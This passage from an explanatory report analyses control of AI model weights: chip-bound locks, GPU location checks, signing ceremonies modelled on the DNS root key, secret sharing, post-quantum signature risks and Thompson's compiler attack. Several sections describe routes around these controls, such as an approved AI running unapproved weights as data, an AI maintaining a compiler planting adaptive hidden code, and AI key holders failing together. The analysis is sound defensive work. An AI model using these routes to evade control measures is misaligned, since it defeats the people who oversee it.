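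Hard locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from the chip itself. One version counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. For a small model, trying all of them at the measured 1.3 seconds each would take 16 days on one machine. Some different GPUs also gave the same count, so a thief could buy a matching one. A better key comes from the state of the memory cells when the chip is switched on, which differs between individual chips and provides more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. However, today's GPUs lack the firmware support for this method.

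If each chip had its own key, the developer could issue 1,000 encrypted files and expect at most 1,000 chips to run them. A key shared by a whole product line would not limit the number of chips this way. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their locks provides security by itself, and they do not try to defend against someone with physical access to an authorized chip. Like any lock on weights, these locks would not stop an altered AI that had no lock.

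All these methods count chips or files, but one chip can run several instances. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) assumes in one calculation that a single H100 serves 32 users at once. On that assumption, 1,000 licensed chips could host 32,000 instances. A guarantee processor would have to count separate sessions to enforce a stricter limit.

### What location checks enforce today

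The controls that companies and governments are now introducing deal with the location of chips, which is a much simpler problem. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US export officials. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large data center can hold. NVIDIA also checks some customers' sites in person. The company was also adding a compliance chief who would report to its chief executive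 and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

Fleet Intelligence uses data from the servers and delays in communication to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A delay sets an upper limit on distance because no signal travels faster than light. If a reference server sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply after time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies

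$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. From Singapore, that includes Bangkok. Petrie and colleagues expect such checks usually to identify no more than the country, although a very close reference server could do better. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its signing key or finding another way to answer for it.

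The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require anti-smuggling checks on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism, which could be location signals or just periodic audits. Rehman objects that operators who know when an audit is coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and argues for random or very short-notice inspections like those for nuclear material.

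The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's own representatives had privately told him they could do it. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the measure in the annual defense bill.

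A GPU in an approved building would pass all these checks even if it were running an altered AI. Location checks could still give a holder of copy authority the list of chips and their owners that it would need for issuing licenses and sending inspectors.

### Chips outside the scheme

Even if every new AI chip had a guarantee processor, condition 1 would still fail because of the chips already in use. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing them refers to frontier AI development, and chips too old for that can still run AIs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a census based on chipmakers' sales records, followed by a recall of some chips to add FlexHEG parts. They expect the census to find most chips, since a fairly small number of companies hold the vast majority. They concede that it could not rule out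 secret government data centers.

The missing chips would matter more for running copies of an AI than for training one. A frontier training run needs many chips working together, so 10,000 scattered ones are of little use. If a copy needs only eight chips, those 10,000 could run 1,250 copies in different places.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs. People already own too many to recall, and states or large companies that bought them in bulk would probably attract attention. Aarne and Petrie add that malicious users would not have the weights of powerful models if those weights never left FlexHEG hardware. This argument is reasonable for secret weights, but it does not apply to models whose weights developers have published. Gomes points out that people can already run compressed versions of these models at home with free tools.

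Home computers can run fairly large models. Vinjam and Narukulla consider one with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 38 GB. The computer has to read roughly all the weights for each token it produces, and a high-end Apple chip can read 400 GB per second, which gives about 10 tokens per second, fast enough for a conversation. So while the exemption makes sense for a limit on frontier training, it would leave a large gap in copy authority. Aarne and Petrie mention a partial remedy, a small tax on general-purpose chips that would encourage makers to sell consumer devices as restricted as game consoles.

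Someone could also make new chips without FlexHEG. Chip factories are relatively easy to watch at present, because fewer than two dozen could produce the more advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari. But a state with its own chip industry could leave the scheme and gradually build a supply of unrestricted chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their rules could not bind such a state permanently.

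They think an agreement could nevertheless be stable. In their model, it holds if a state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. These figures are close to break-even. If losing is worth nothing and the existing balance is worth 1, breaking the agreement is worth about $0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 = 1.01$. A government that valued victory more highly, or feared catastrophe less, would have reason to leave.

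### Running an unapproved AI inside an approved one

Even if every chip in the world enforced the rule, an approved AI could run unapproved weights by treating them as data. A general-purpose computer can run one program inside another, as a PC does when it runs games written for an old console. The signature check would succeed because the weights loaded into the chip would be the approved ones.

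The easiest method for an AI that can write and run programs is to write a short one that loads the other weights and runs them on the GPU at full speed. A guarantee processor could prevent this by allowing only the operations in the signed compute graph. The AI could still run the weights on the server's ordinary processor, which may be outside the enclosure. In the *Attestable Audits* tests, a model ran about 100 times slower on four ordinary processor cores than on a GPU.

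If the AI cannot run programs at all, it could still do the arithmetic by writing it out. This would be absurdly slow. A model with $N$ weights performs roughly $2N$ operations for each token it writes. If it needs 10 tokens to write out one multiplication and add the result to a running total, that takes $20N$ operations, whereas a chip could do the same work directly in two. The slowdown is then

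$$\frac{20N}{2} = 10N,$$

or 700 billion for a model with 70 billion weights. At 100 tokens per second, simulating even a tiny network of one million weights would take about 28 hours for each token.

| How the unapproved weights run | Slowdown | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate program on the GPU | None | Operations missing from the signed graph |
| On four ordinary processor cores | About 100 times | Checks on the ordinary processor as well |
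| As arithmetic the approved AI writes out | About 700 billion times | The content and amount of its writing |

There may be faster methods between the last two. The attention step in most language models multiplies matrices that both depend on the input, so carefully chosen inputs might make an approved network do useful calculations for another one. This would be difficult because the input first passes through the approved weights, but the GPU would perform exactly the operations in the signed graph.

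Hardware cannot detect every simulation. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can always determine what an arbitrary program will do. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters, since a guarantee processor can log what a chip does instead of predicting it. Logging works well for counting operations, but identifying an AI is harder. Multiplying by a matrix looks the same whether the numbers came from the master weights or elsewhere, so the guarantee processor would need to track where each block of data came from.

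Limits on training face a related problem, because a developer could hide the results of an earlier training run in data that supposedly came from outside. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors inspect such data, delaying it, or limiting how much can enter without an explanation. A limit would work well against imported weights if the AI needed little input. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each is 16 GB, so importing it at one megabyte a day would take 44 years. But an AI that watches video needs far more than a megabyte a day, and an AI that can run programs could train a new network instead of importing one.

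Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could also hide a large system by building it from several smaller networks, each of which would pass the checks on the chip running it. The chips would have no simple way to detect that the networks belonged together.

The most practical approach is probably to restrict AI chips to signed compute graphs and let approved AIs run their own programs only on computers too slow for a large AI. This would rule out some valuable work, such as experiments on new models, unless the key holder made exceptions. An altered AI could also still run slowly on the unrestricted computers. If it ran 100 times slower, it would need 100 times as much hardware to do the same work in the same time, so it would have trouble multiplying. But a single slow copy could preserve the altered weights until faster hardware became available.

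### A chip that rival states could trust

If the United States and China agreed to use FlexHEG, each would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the design. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to address this. The two countries could review an existing design together, create a new one together, or combine parts from both sides so that neither has to trust the other's parts.

Reviewing an existing design would be quickest, and public designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan, already exist. Review suits the guarantee processor's circuits and software, which experts can check with mathematical methods, but it may miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. If the states designed the chip together, each would have to justify its choices to the other as they worked, which would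 make such a flaw harder to introduce. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially important for the enclosure, because physical security is harder to prove.

If the states could not work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would be useless without a matching weakness in the other. But either side could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest a version with three processors that decide by majority, so that no single processor could shut down a chip.

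The processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted. One side's enclosure could go inside the other's, or each side could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each side build its rival's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system might let one side disable the other's chips.

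The states would also have to make sure factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each side stay at the factories and that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of some chips.

By the same calculation as for leaks from many servers, if 1,000 devices were altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With about 3,000 altered devices, the chance would be 95%. If the tests can reliably detect alterations, sampling would be quite effective against a state that wanted enough altered chips for a secret training run. However, the chance of sampling a single altered device is only 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract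 a powerful model. They would therefore also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that whoever altered one could not choose where it went.

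## Who may sign, and how long a signature can be trusted

Even if inspectors confirmed that every chip matched the agreed design, the chips would run any weights with a valid signature. Condition 3, that the key signs only what it should, therefore depends on who can use the key and whether an outsider can forge its signatures. The operators of the internet's domain name system have guarded a similarly important key in public since 2010. Forgery became a more pressing concern in late 2026, when AI companies reported weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

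### The root key of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. The root key signs a set of working keys, which the company Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains such as .org. Resolvers use that list to check the keys of the domains on it. Resolvers around the world store the public half of the root key as their root of trust. The root key is probably the closest existing equivalent to a key for master weights, because a single key holder's signature affects machines in every country.

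IANA operates the key. It is a function of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the private key to stay inside hardware security modules, sealed computers that sign data without revealing the key. The key may leave them only when encrypted, for backup or transport.

Signing ceremonies take place in two guarded facilities in the United States. A month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID (2023), Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys for the next calendar quarter. Staff from ICANN and Verisign attend the ceremony with external auditors and volunteers from the internet's technical community. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the volunteers describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. Some participants hold keys to the safes and others to the boxes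 inside them, so nobody can reach everything alone.

Each facility has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and three of them must be present to switch on the module and stay until it is off. Each officer's box contains a smartcard for the module. The smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN is probably not meant to keep anyone out. The locks, the seals and the number of people watching provide the protection.

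IANA allows the root key to be used only to sign the set of DNS keys and to prove that IANA holds it. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, which limits how long a mistaken one can do harm.

A holder of copy authority could adopt nearly all of this. The officers would check that the hash on the module's screen matched the one the reviewers had published, and the module would then sign it. This would prevent an engineer from slipping an altered file into the release queue. It would not help if the reviewers had approved a dangerous AI, because the officers check only a 64-character hash and cannot judge the billions of weights it represents.

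### Splitting a key among seven people

A fire could destroy the modules, so IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key. It divides the key that decrypts them among seven recovery key share holders so that no one person can misuse or lose it. Any five of them can reconstruct it. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the holders prove once a year that they still have their smartcards, and in an emergency they must reach a facility within about 48 to 72 hours.

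Secret sharing usually works by hiding the secret in a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and computes points on the line

$$f(x) = 5 + 3x,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are $f(1) = 8$, $f(2) = 0$ and $f(3) = 3$. The holders of the shares 8 and 0 subtract to find the slope, $0 - 8 = -8$, which is the same as 3 when only remainders count. Going back one step from $f(1)$ gives the secret, $8 - 3 = 5$.

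A person who holds only the share $f(1) = 8$ learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 1 with a slope of 7 would also give this share, as would a secret of 2 with a slope of 6. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits the share with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope.

To require five people, the dealer uses a polynomial with four random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4.$$

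The secret is $s = f(0)$. Holders 1 to 5 can recover it by computing

$$s = 5f(1) - 10f(2) + 10f(3) - 5f(4) + f(5),$$

and any other five holders can do the same with different multipliers. Four holders who pool their shares still know nothing about $s$. The scheme therefore survives the loss of any two shares and the dishonesty of any four holders.

Secret sharing is vulnerable when the secret is reconstructed, because whoever controls the machine that combines the shares gets the whole secret. The FlexHEG rule avoids this by having a chip accept an update once enough separate parties have signed it, so nobody ever assembles a master key.

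### Holders who fail together

A five-of-seven rule makes corruption very unlikely if the holders are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of bribing, threatening or deceiving any given holder. The probability of corrupting at least five is

$$\sum_{i=5}^{7}\binom{7}{i}(0.05)^i(0.95)^{7-i} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 in a million. But if all seven holders were copies of one AI, and whatever corrupted one corrupted them all, the probability would be 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. The seven shares would then protect the key no better than one.

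A few copies among otherwise independent holders also do considerable damage:

| Copies of the same AI among the seven | Chance of corrupting at least five, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 (all holders independent) | 6 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 700 |
| 4 | 7,100 |
| 5 or more | 50,000 |

Real copies would not always fail together, since they could have different instructions and memories. But an attacker who obtained one copy could try thousands of arguments on it in private and use the best one on the others, which is impossible with human officers. If even a tenth of the 5% risk comes from causes that affect every holder at once, the chance of losing the key is at least about 0.5%, however many holders there are. Using AIs from different developers should help, but they could share weaknesses if they learned from much of the same data.

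The key is also more likely to be unavailable when needed if its holders are copies of one another. If each of seven independent holders has a 5% chance of being out of action, fewer than five will be available about 0.4% of the time. If the seven are copies that break down together, that rises to 5%.

IANA selects people whose failures should be independent. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists recovery share holders from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago, and two from the United States. None may have a direct affiliation with Verisign, ICANN or the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremonies. But both facilities are in the United States, so the foreign holders all depend on being able to enter the country. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA revised its policy to cover producing extra signatures in advance if it had reason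 to fear that it could not hold later ceremonies.

### The key change of October 2026

The operators also have to replace the root key occasionally. They planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because of confusing signals from the root servers, according to ICANN (2018).

The second change took place on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports of effects on some systems and was still assessing them.

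The rollover was slow by design. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates. IANA generated the new key in April 2024, after abandoning one from the year before, and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves were due to trust the new key after seeing it signed by the old one continuously for 30 days. IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and remove it in March. IANA waited nearly two and a half years after generating the new key to sign with it, but could have switched sooner in an emergency because the new key was already on standby.

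The 30-day wait gives the operators a chance to notice if a thief uses the old key to introduce a false successor. But resolvers accept the new key only because the old one has signed it. If an outsider could forge the old key's signatures, a resolver could not tell the true successor from a false one. An AI chip that replaced its trusted keys this way would have the same problem.

Both changes replaced one RSA key with another. Moving from RSA, an older signature scheme, to a different scheme is harder because every resolver needs software that can check the new kind of signature. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (Pavez, 2026) presents IANA's plan to move to an elliptic-curve scheme using the P-256 curve. IANA would generate the new key in 2027, sign with both schemes for a while, and retire RSA by 2030, or in 2029 according to its *Proposal for a Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*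 (2026). ICANN's security committee supported the change, and SSAC (2026) notes that the root has relied on RSA since 2010. Ten months after the proposal, the US government advised many organizations to skip this step and move directly to newer schemes.

### What AI companies found in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, rely on lattice problems being hard. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, the general type these standards use.

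The algorithm's advantage is that the number of operations it needs grows more slowly with the size of the problem. If the number of operations grows as $2^n$, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises it from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. If it grows as $n^{\log_2 n}$, the same doubling raises it only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$. Anthropic's algorithm has this slower kind of growth, but these formulas leave out constants, which are enormous in this case. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The standards also keep $n$ at 256 and increase security by adding more components, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly.

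CIRG expects the attack to improve but is unsure whether it will ever take less computation than the older attacks. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes in use today with far less effort. Anthropic found no faster attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

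On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices then warned that AI companies had told the government about other new findings that affect the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography at once. It did not identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*).

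Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods.

By December 3, NIST (2026) had assessed Anthropic's reported results. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organizations to speed up the transition. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assessment appears to cover only the published lattice work.

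In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that the undisclosed findings concern shorter elliptic curves, including P-256. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) finds this plausible but also considers an innocent explanation, that the NSA did not want to encourage anything weaker than necessary. The NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken these schemes, but it tells operators to look for P-256, among other methods, which makes P-256 a doubtful choice for a new DNS root key in 2027.

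A US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important government systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest. According to Soghoian, NIST plans to release a faster timetable for retiring older schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

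### Old chips and forged signatures

Software can change signature schemes much faster than hardware can. Garrett reports that Chrome's timetable for ending its trust in certain P-256 certificates gave the companies that issue them little more than a week to adapt. Among the security chips Garrett discusses, which store a computer's identity keys, most that are more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. The NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement."

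A chip that enforces copy authority would contain a public key, or its hash, and the code for checking one kind of signature. If somebody discovered in 2035 how to calculate that scheme's private keys from its public ones, they could sign an altered AI without stealing anything, because the public key is available to everyone. Every chip that still used the scheme would accept the altered AI. The ceremony, the vault and the seven share holders could all work as intended and still not prevent this. The console's signature check also worked as intended when Sony's reuse of a random number revealed its private key.

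If the signature failed, most of the safeguards around it would fail too. A chip that requires an expiring license would accept a forged one. Fuses like those that stop a console from returning to old software would even help the attacker, who could give the altered weights the highest version number the chip can count to. Once the chip had installed them, it would reject the real master weights as out of date.

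Replacing encryption later does not protect weights that have already been stolen, because a thief can keep the encrypted copy until somebody breaks the encryption. A forged signature, however, works only on a machine that still accepts the scheme when the forger is ready, so the holder of copy authority can prevent the harm by changing every machine in time. A machine whose check cannot be changed remains exposed for as long as it runs. If a company buys such a chip in 2027 and uses it for ten years, the chip will still accept the old signatures six years after the US deadline for replacing them in the most important systems.

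### What each scheme assumes

All practical signature schemes rely on some calculation being too hard for an attacker. For RSA, that calculation is factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Small products are easy to factor (3,233 is 53 × 61), but a 2,048-bit product has more than 600 digits.

Elliptic-curve schemes use a rule for adding points on a curve. The signer starts from a public point, adds it to itself a secret number of times, and publishes the result. An attacker has to find the secret number from these two points. A large quantum computer could solve both this problem and factoring efficiently.

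Lattice-based schemes such as ML-DSA can be understood through equations with small errors. Given enough exact equations, such as $3s_1 + 5s_2 = 21$ and $2s_1 + s_2 = 7$, a student can find $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 3$. If the signer adds a small unknown error to each equation, combining the equations in the usual way also combines the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors soon hide the answer. The extra structure that Anthropic's algorithm exploits keeps the keys and signatures small.

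Hash-based signatures assume only that the hash function is secure. The other schemes need a secure hash function too, since they also sign hashes.

| Scheme | Problem that must stay hard | Would a large quantum computer solve it? | Signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factoring the product of two large primes | Yes | 256 to 384 bytes |
| Elliptic curve | Finding how many times the signer added a point to itself | Yes | 64 to 96 bytes |
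| Lattice (ML-DSA) | Solving equations that contain small errors | No practical method known | 2.4 to 4.6 KB |
| Hash (SLH-DSA) | Finding an input that produces a given hash | No practical method known | 7.9 to 50 KB |

The sizes are for common versions of each scheme. Large signatures are a nuisance for websites, which send several with every new connection. They hardly matter for an AI, since a 50 KB signature makes a 100 GB file 0.00005% larger.

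### A signature made from hashes

The simplest hash-based scheme can sign one bit, where 1 might mean "approved" and 0 "withdrawn." The signer picks two long random numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, keeps them secret, and publishes their hashes:

$$y_0 = H(x_0), \qquad y_1 = H(x_1).$$

To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals $x_1$. Anyone can hash it and confirm that the result is $y_1$. A forger who wants to sign 0 would have to invert the hash function to find a number whose hash is $y_0$. A quantum computer would speed up the search, but not nearly enough to make forgery practical.

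To sign a file, the signer first computes its 256-bit hash, then signs each bit by revealing one secret from a separate pair. The public key is 512 hashes (16 KB), and the signature is the 256 revealed secrets (8 KB).

Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature. If the signer in the one-bit example later signs 0 as well, both secrets are public and anyone can sign either bit. With 256 bits, security weakens more gradually. Two files' hashes differ in about half their bits, so after two signatures an attacker has both secrets for about 128 positions. The attacker still needs a file whose hash matches the signed hashes in the other 128, which is infeasible to find. After five signatures, only about 16 positions must match, and the attacker could find a match in about 65,000 attempts by making small changes to a malicious file.

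A hash tree makes the scheme practical. The signer might generate 1,024 one-time keys and use their hashes as the blocks at the bottom of a tree with ten levels of pairing. The chip has to store only the 32-byte root. Each signature includes the one-time public key and the ten hashes that connect it to the root.

The signer must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. Backups of the kind IANA keeps make this harder, because restoring an old backup could also restore an old record, and the signer might then use a key twice. Giving each facility its own part of the tree would reduce the risk. SLH-DSA, NIST's general-purpose hash-based standard, needs no such record because it chooses from so many keys that dangerous reuse is extremely unlikely. This is part of why its signatures are so large.

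A holder of copy authority would sign only a few versions a year, so it could easily accept slow signing and large signatures in exchange for relying on fewer assumptions. Hash functions can fail too, and researchers have found pairs of files with the same hash for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. With such a pair, an insider could submit harmless weights for review and later swap in a malicious file with the same hash. No signature scheme would prevent this, because the signature would be genuine.

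### Permanent and replaceable roots

The most permanent design has no signing key. The factory writes the hash of the master weights into the chip, which then runs only those weights. An attacker therefore has no key to steal, no keyholders to corrupt and no signature scheme to break. However, if the master weights turned out to be dangerous, nobody could withdraw them without replacing the chips.

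Permanently storing a public key in the chip allows the holder of copy authority to approve new weights, but the chip then depends on one signature scheme for life. To avoid this, the designers could make the scheme replaceable. CIRG recommends systems in which operators can quickly replace individual schemes, an ability the security industry calls cryptographic agility.

This is clearly good advice for ordinary software, but for copy authority it creates another danger, because anyone who can replace the scheme can also install a different key. Someone who corrupted five of seven share holders could do this, as could a government that seized the organization in charge. The new key holder could then approve its own AI and make every chip reject instructions from the previous key holder. With a permanent key, a thief could sign an altered AI but could not stop the rightful holder from signing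 too.

The chip also has to verify that a replacement key is genuine. If it accepts any replacement signed with the old key, the procedure works only until somebody breaks the old signature scheme. After that, an attacker can install a new key as easily as the rightful holder can, and whoever reaches the chip first controls its key. The rightful holder therefore has to replace the key before the scheme is broken. The AI companies gave the government some warning in 2026, but a hostile person who discovered a break would not.

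A sensible compromise would be to give each chip a second public key for a hash-based signature scheme at the factory, and use it only to authorize changes of scheme. The matching private key could stay in a vault for years. Everyday approvals would use a faster scheme, and an attacker who broke it could not install a new key. The chip would need a way to stop accepting the broken scheme as soon as the replacement arrived. Until then, a forger could still get an altered AI accepted.

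Requiring two signatures for everyday approvals, from schemes based on different mathematics, would narrow this gap, and CIRG encourages such hybrids. Suppose each scheme has an independent 10% chance of failing during a chip's lifetime. If the chip requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both schemes, and the chance of that is 1%. If it accepts either signature, breaking one scheme is enough, and the chance rises to 19%. Accepting either, which designers may want to do during a changeover so that old and new files both work, therefore makes the chip less secure than it was with one scheme. The 1% figure assumes that the schemes fail independently, but an AI good enough at mathematics to break one may break the other in the same year. This is another reason to include a hash-based scheme, which gives an attacker less mathematical structure to exploit.

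The chip could also wait 30 days before adopting a new key, as DNS resolvers do. During that time the other holders of key shares, or the public, could notice an improper replacement and object. But the chip would need a clock that its operator could not alter and some way to receive the objection. An operator who wanted the false key could block the objection, unless the chip required a fresh statement from several independent parties that nobody had objected. Those parties could then block a legitimate replacement by withholding the statement.

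None of these measures helps a chip already sold with a single, unchangeable signature scheme. If that scheme fails, the holder of copy authority has to find the chip and remove it. The census of AI chips that Aarne and Petrie propose would therefore need to record each chip's signature scheme, so that inspectors would know which chips to collect first.

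## Thompson's compiler and altered chips: when the tools cannot be trusted

A secure signature scheme doesn't help if someone has altered the program that checks the signatures or the chip that runs it. Reviewers can read the source code that programmers write, but the machine runs an executable, which a program called a compiler translates from that code. A corrupted compiler could turn a correct signature check into one that also accepts an attacker's files. Chips raise the same problem, because engineers review the design but the factory determines what ends up in the silicon.

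### Thompson's argument

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the best-known version of this attack when accepting the Turing Award, a major prize in computing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. This sounds impossible, since the program would seem to need a copy of itself inside itself, and another inside that. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this English instruction:

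> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted phrase writes the same line again. A program built this way can also carry and copy any amount of other code.

Thompson then turns to compilers, which programmers often write in the language they translate, using the old version to compile the new one. Information can therefore remain in the executable after programmers remove it from the source. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. A programmer writes 11 in the compiler's source once and compiles it. The new compiler can translate the symbol for a vertical tab, so the programmer replaces the number in the source with that symbol. Each version of the compiler then passes the number on to the next.

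Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognized the Unix program that checks passwords and inserted code to accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete both changes from the source. The clean source still produces a corrupted compiler, which still produces a corrupted password check.

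An attacker trying to defeat copy authority would target the loading rule instead of the password check. Attestation might not reveal the change, because reviewers find the expected measurement by compiling the approved source and hashing the result. If they use the corrupted compiler, they get the hash of the corrupted program, and every machine running that program would pass attestation.

### What it proves

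Thompson concludes that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His argument proves only that reading source code and recompiling it with the same tools cannot rule out a hidden change in the executable. It does not show that any compiler in use is corrupted, or that such a change would be impossible to find. An expert could in principle see the extra instructions in the executable, but a large compiler has far too many instructions for people to check this way.

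An attacker also needs access to the compiler's executable at least once. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that if programmers rewrite the target program enough, the hidden code may fail to recognize it, or may act on the wrong program and be discovered. An attacker can plant many narrow changes so that some keep working. An AI that maintained the compiler could do this more effectively by adapting the hidden code to each rewrite.

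The idea for the attack came partly from an Air Force study Thompson had read of another operating system, Multics. Wheeler identifies the study as a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. For decades afterward, many people in computer security believed that a successful attack of this kind could not be detected.

### Compiling the compiler twice

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) explains why several obvious remedies fail. Users could insist on source code and compile everything themselves, but their own compiler may already be corrupted. They could switch to a language run by an interpreter, a program that executes code directly, but a corrupted compiler may have produced the interpreter.

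Wheeler developed a better remedy from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It uses another compiler as a check on the one under suspicion. Let $A$ be the suspected compiler's executable, $s$ its published source code, and $T$ a different compiler for the same language. Write $c(s, X)$ for the executable that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The investigator compiles the source twice,

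$$B_1 = c(s, T), \qquad B_2 = c(s, B_1),$$

and compares $B_2$ with $A$ bit by bit. Wheeler calls this diverse double-compiling.

$B_1$ will not match $A$, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if $A$ faithfully implements its source $s$, both programs implement the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling $s$ with $A$ produces $A$, so compiling $s$ with $B_1$ should also produce $A$.

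| Executable | What it does | Style of its machine code |
|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | What $s$ describes | $T$'s |
| $B_2$ | What $s$ describes | $A$'s |
| $A$, if honest | What $s$ describes | $A$'s |
| $A$, if corrupted | What $s$ describes, plus the hidden changes | $A$'s, with extra code |

If $A$ is corrupted, its hidden code does not appear in $s$, and an uncorrupted $T$ would not add it. $B_2$ then lacks the hidden code and does not match $A$. This version of the procedure assumes that $A$ compiled itself. If a different compiler produced $A$, the investigator first compiles that compiler's source with $T$.

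Wheeler recommends first compiling $s$ with $A$ to confirm that the result is $A$. A corrupted compiler passes this check too, but a failure shows that the investigator has the wrong source or settings. Such failures were common, because organizations often don't record everything needed to repeat a compilation.

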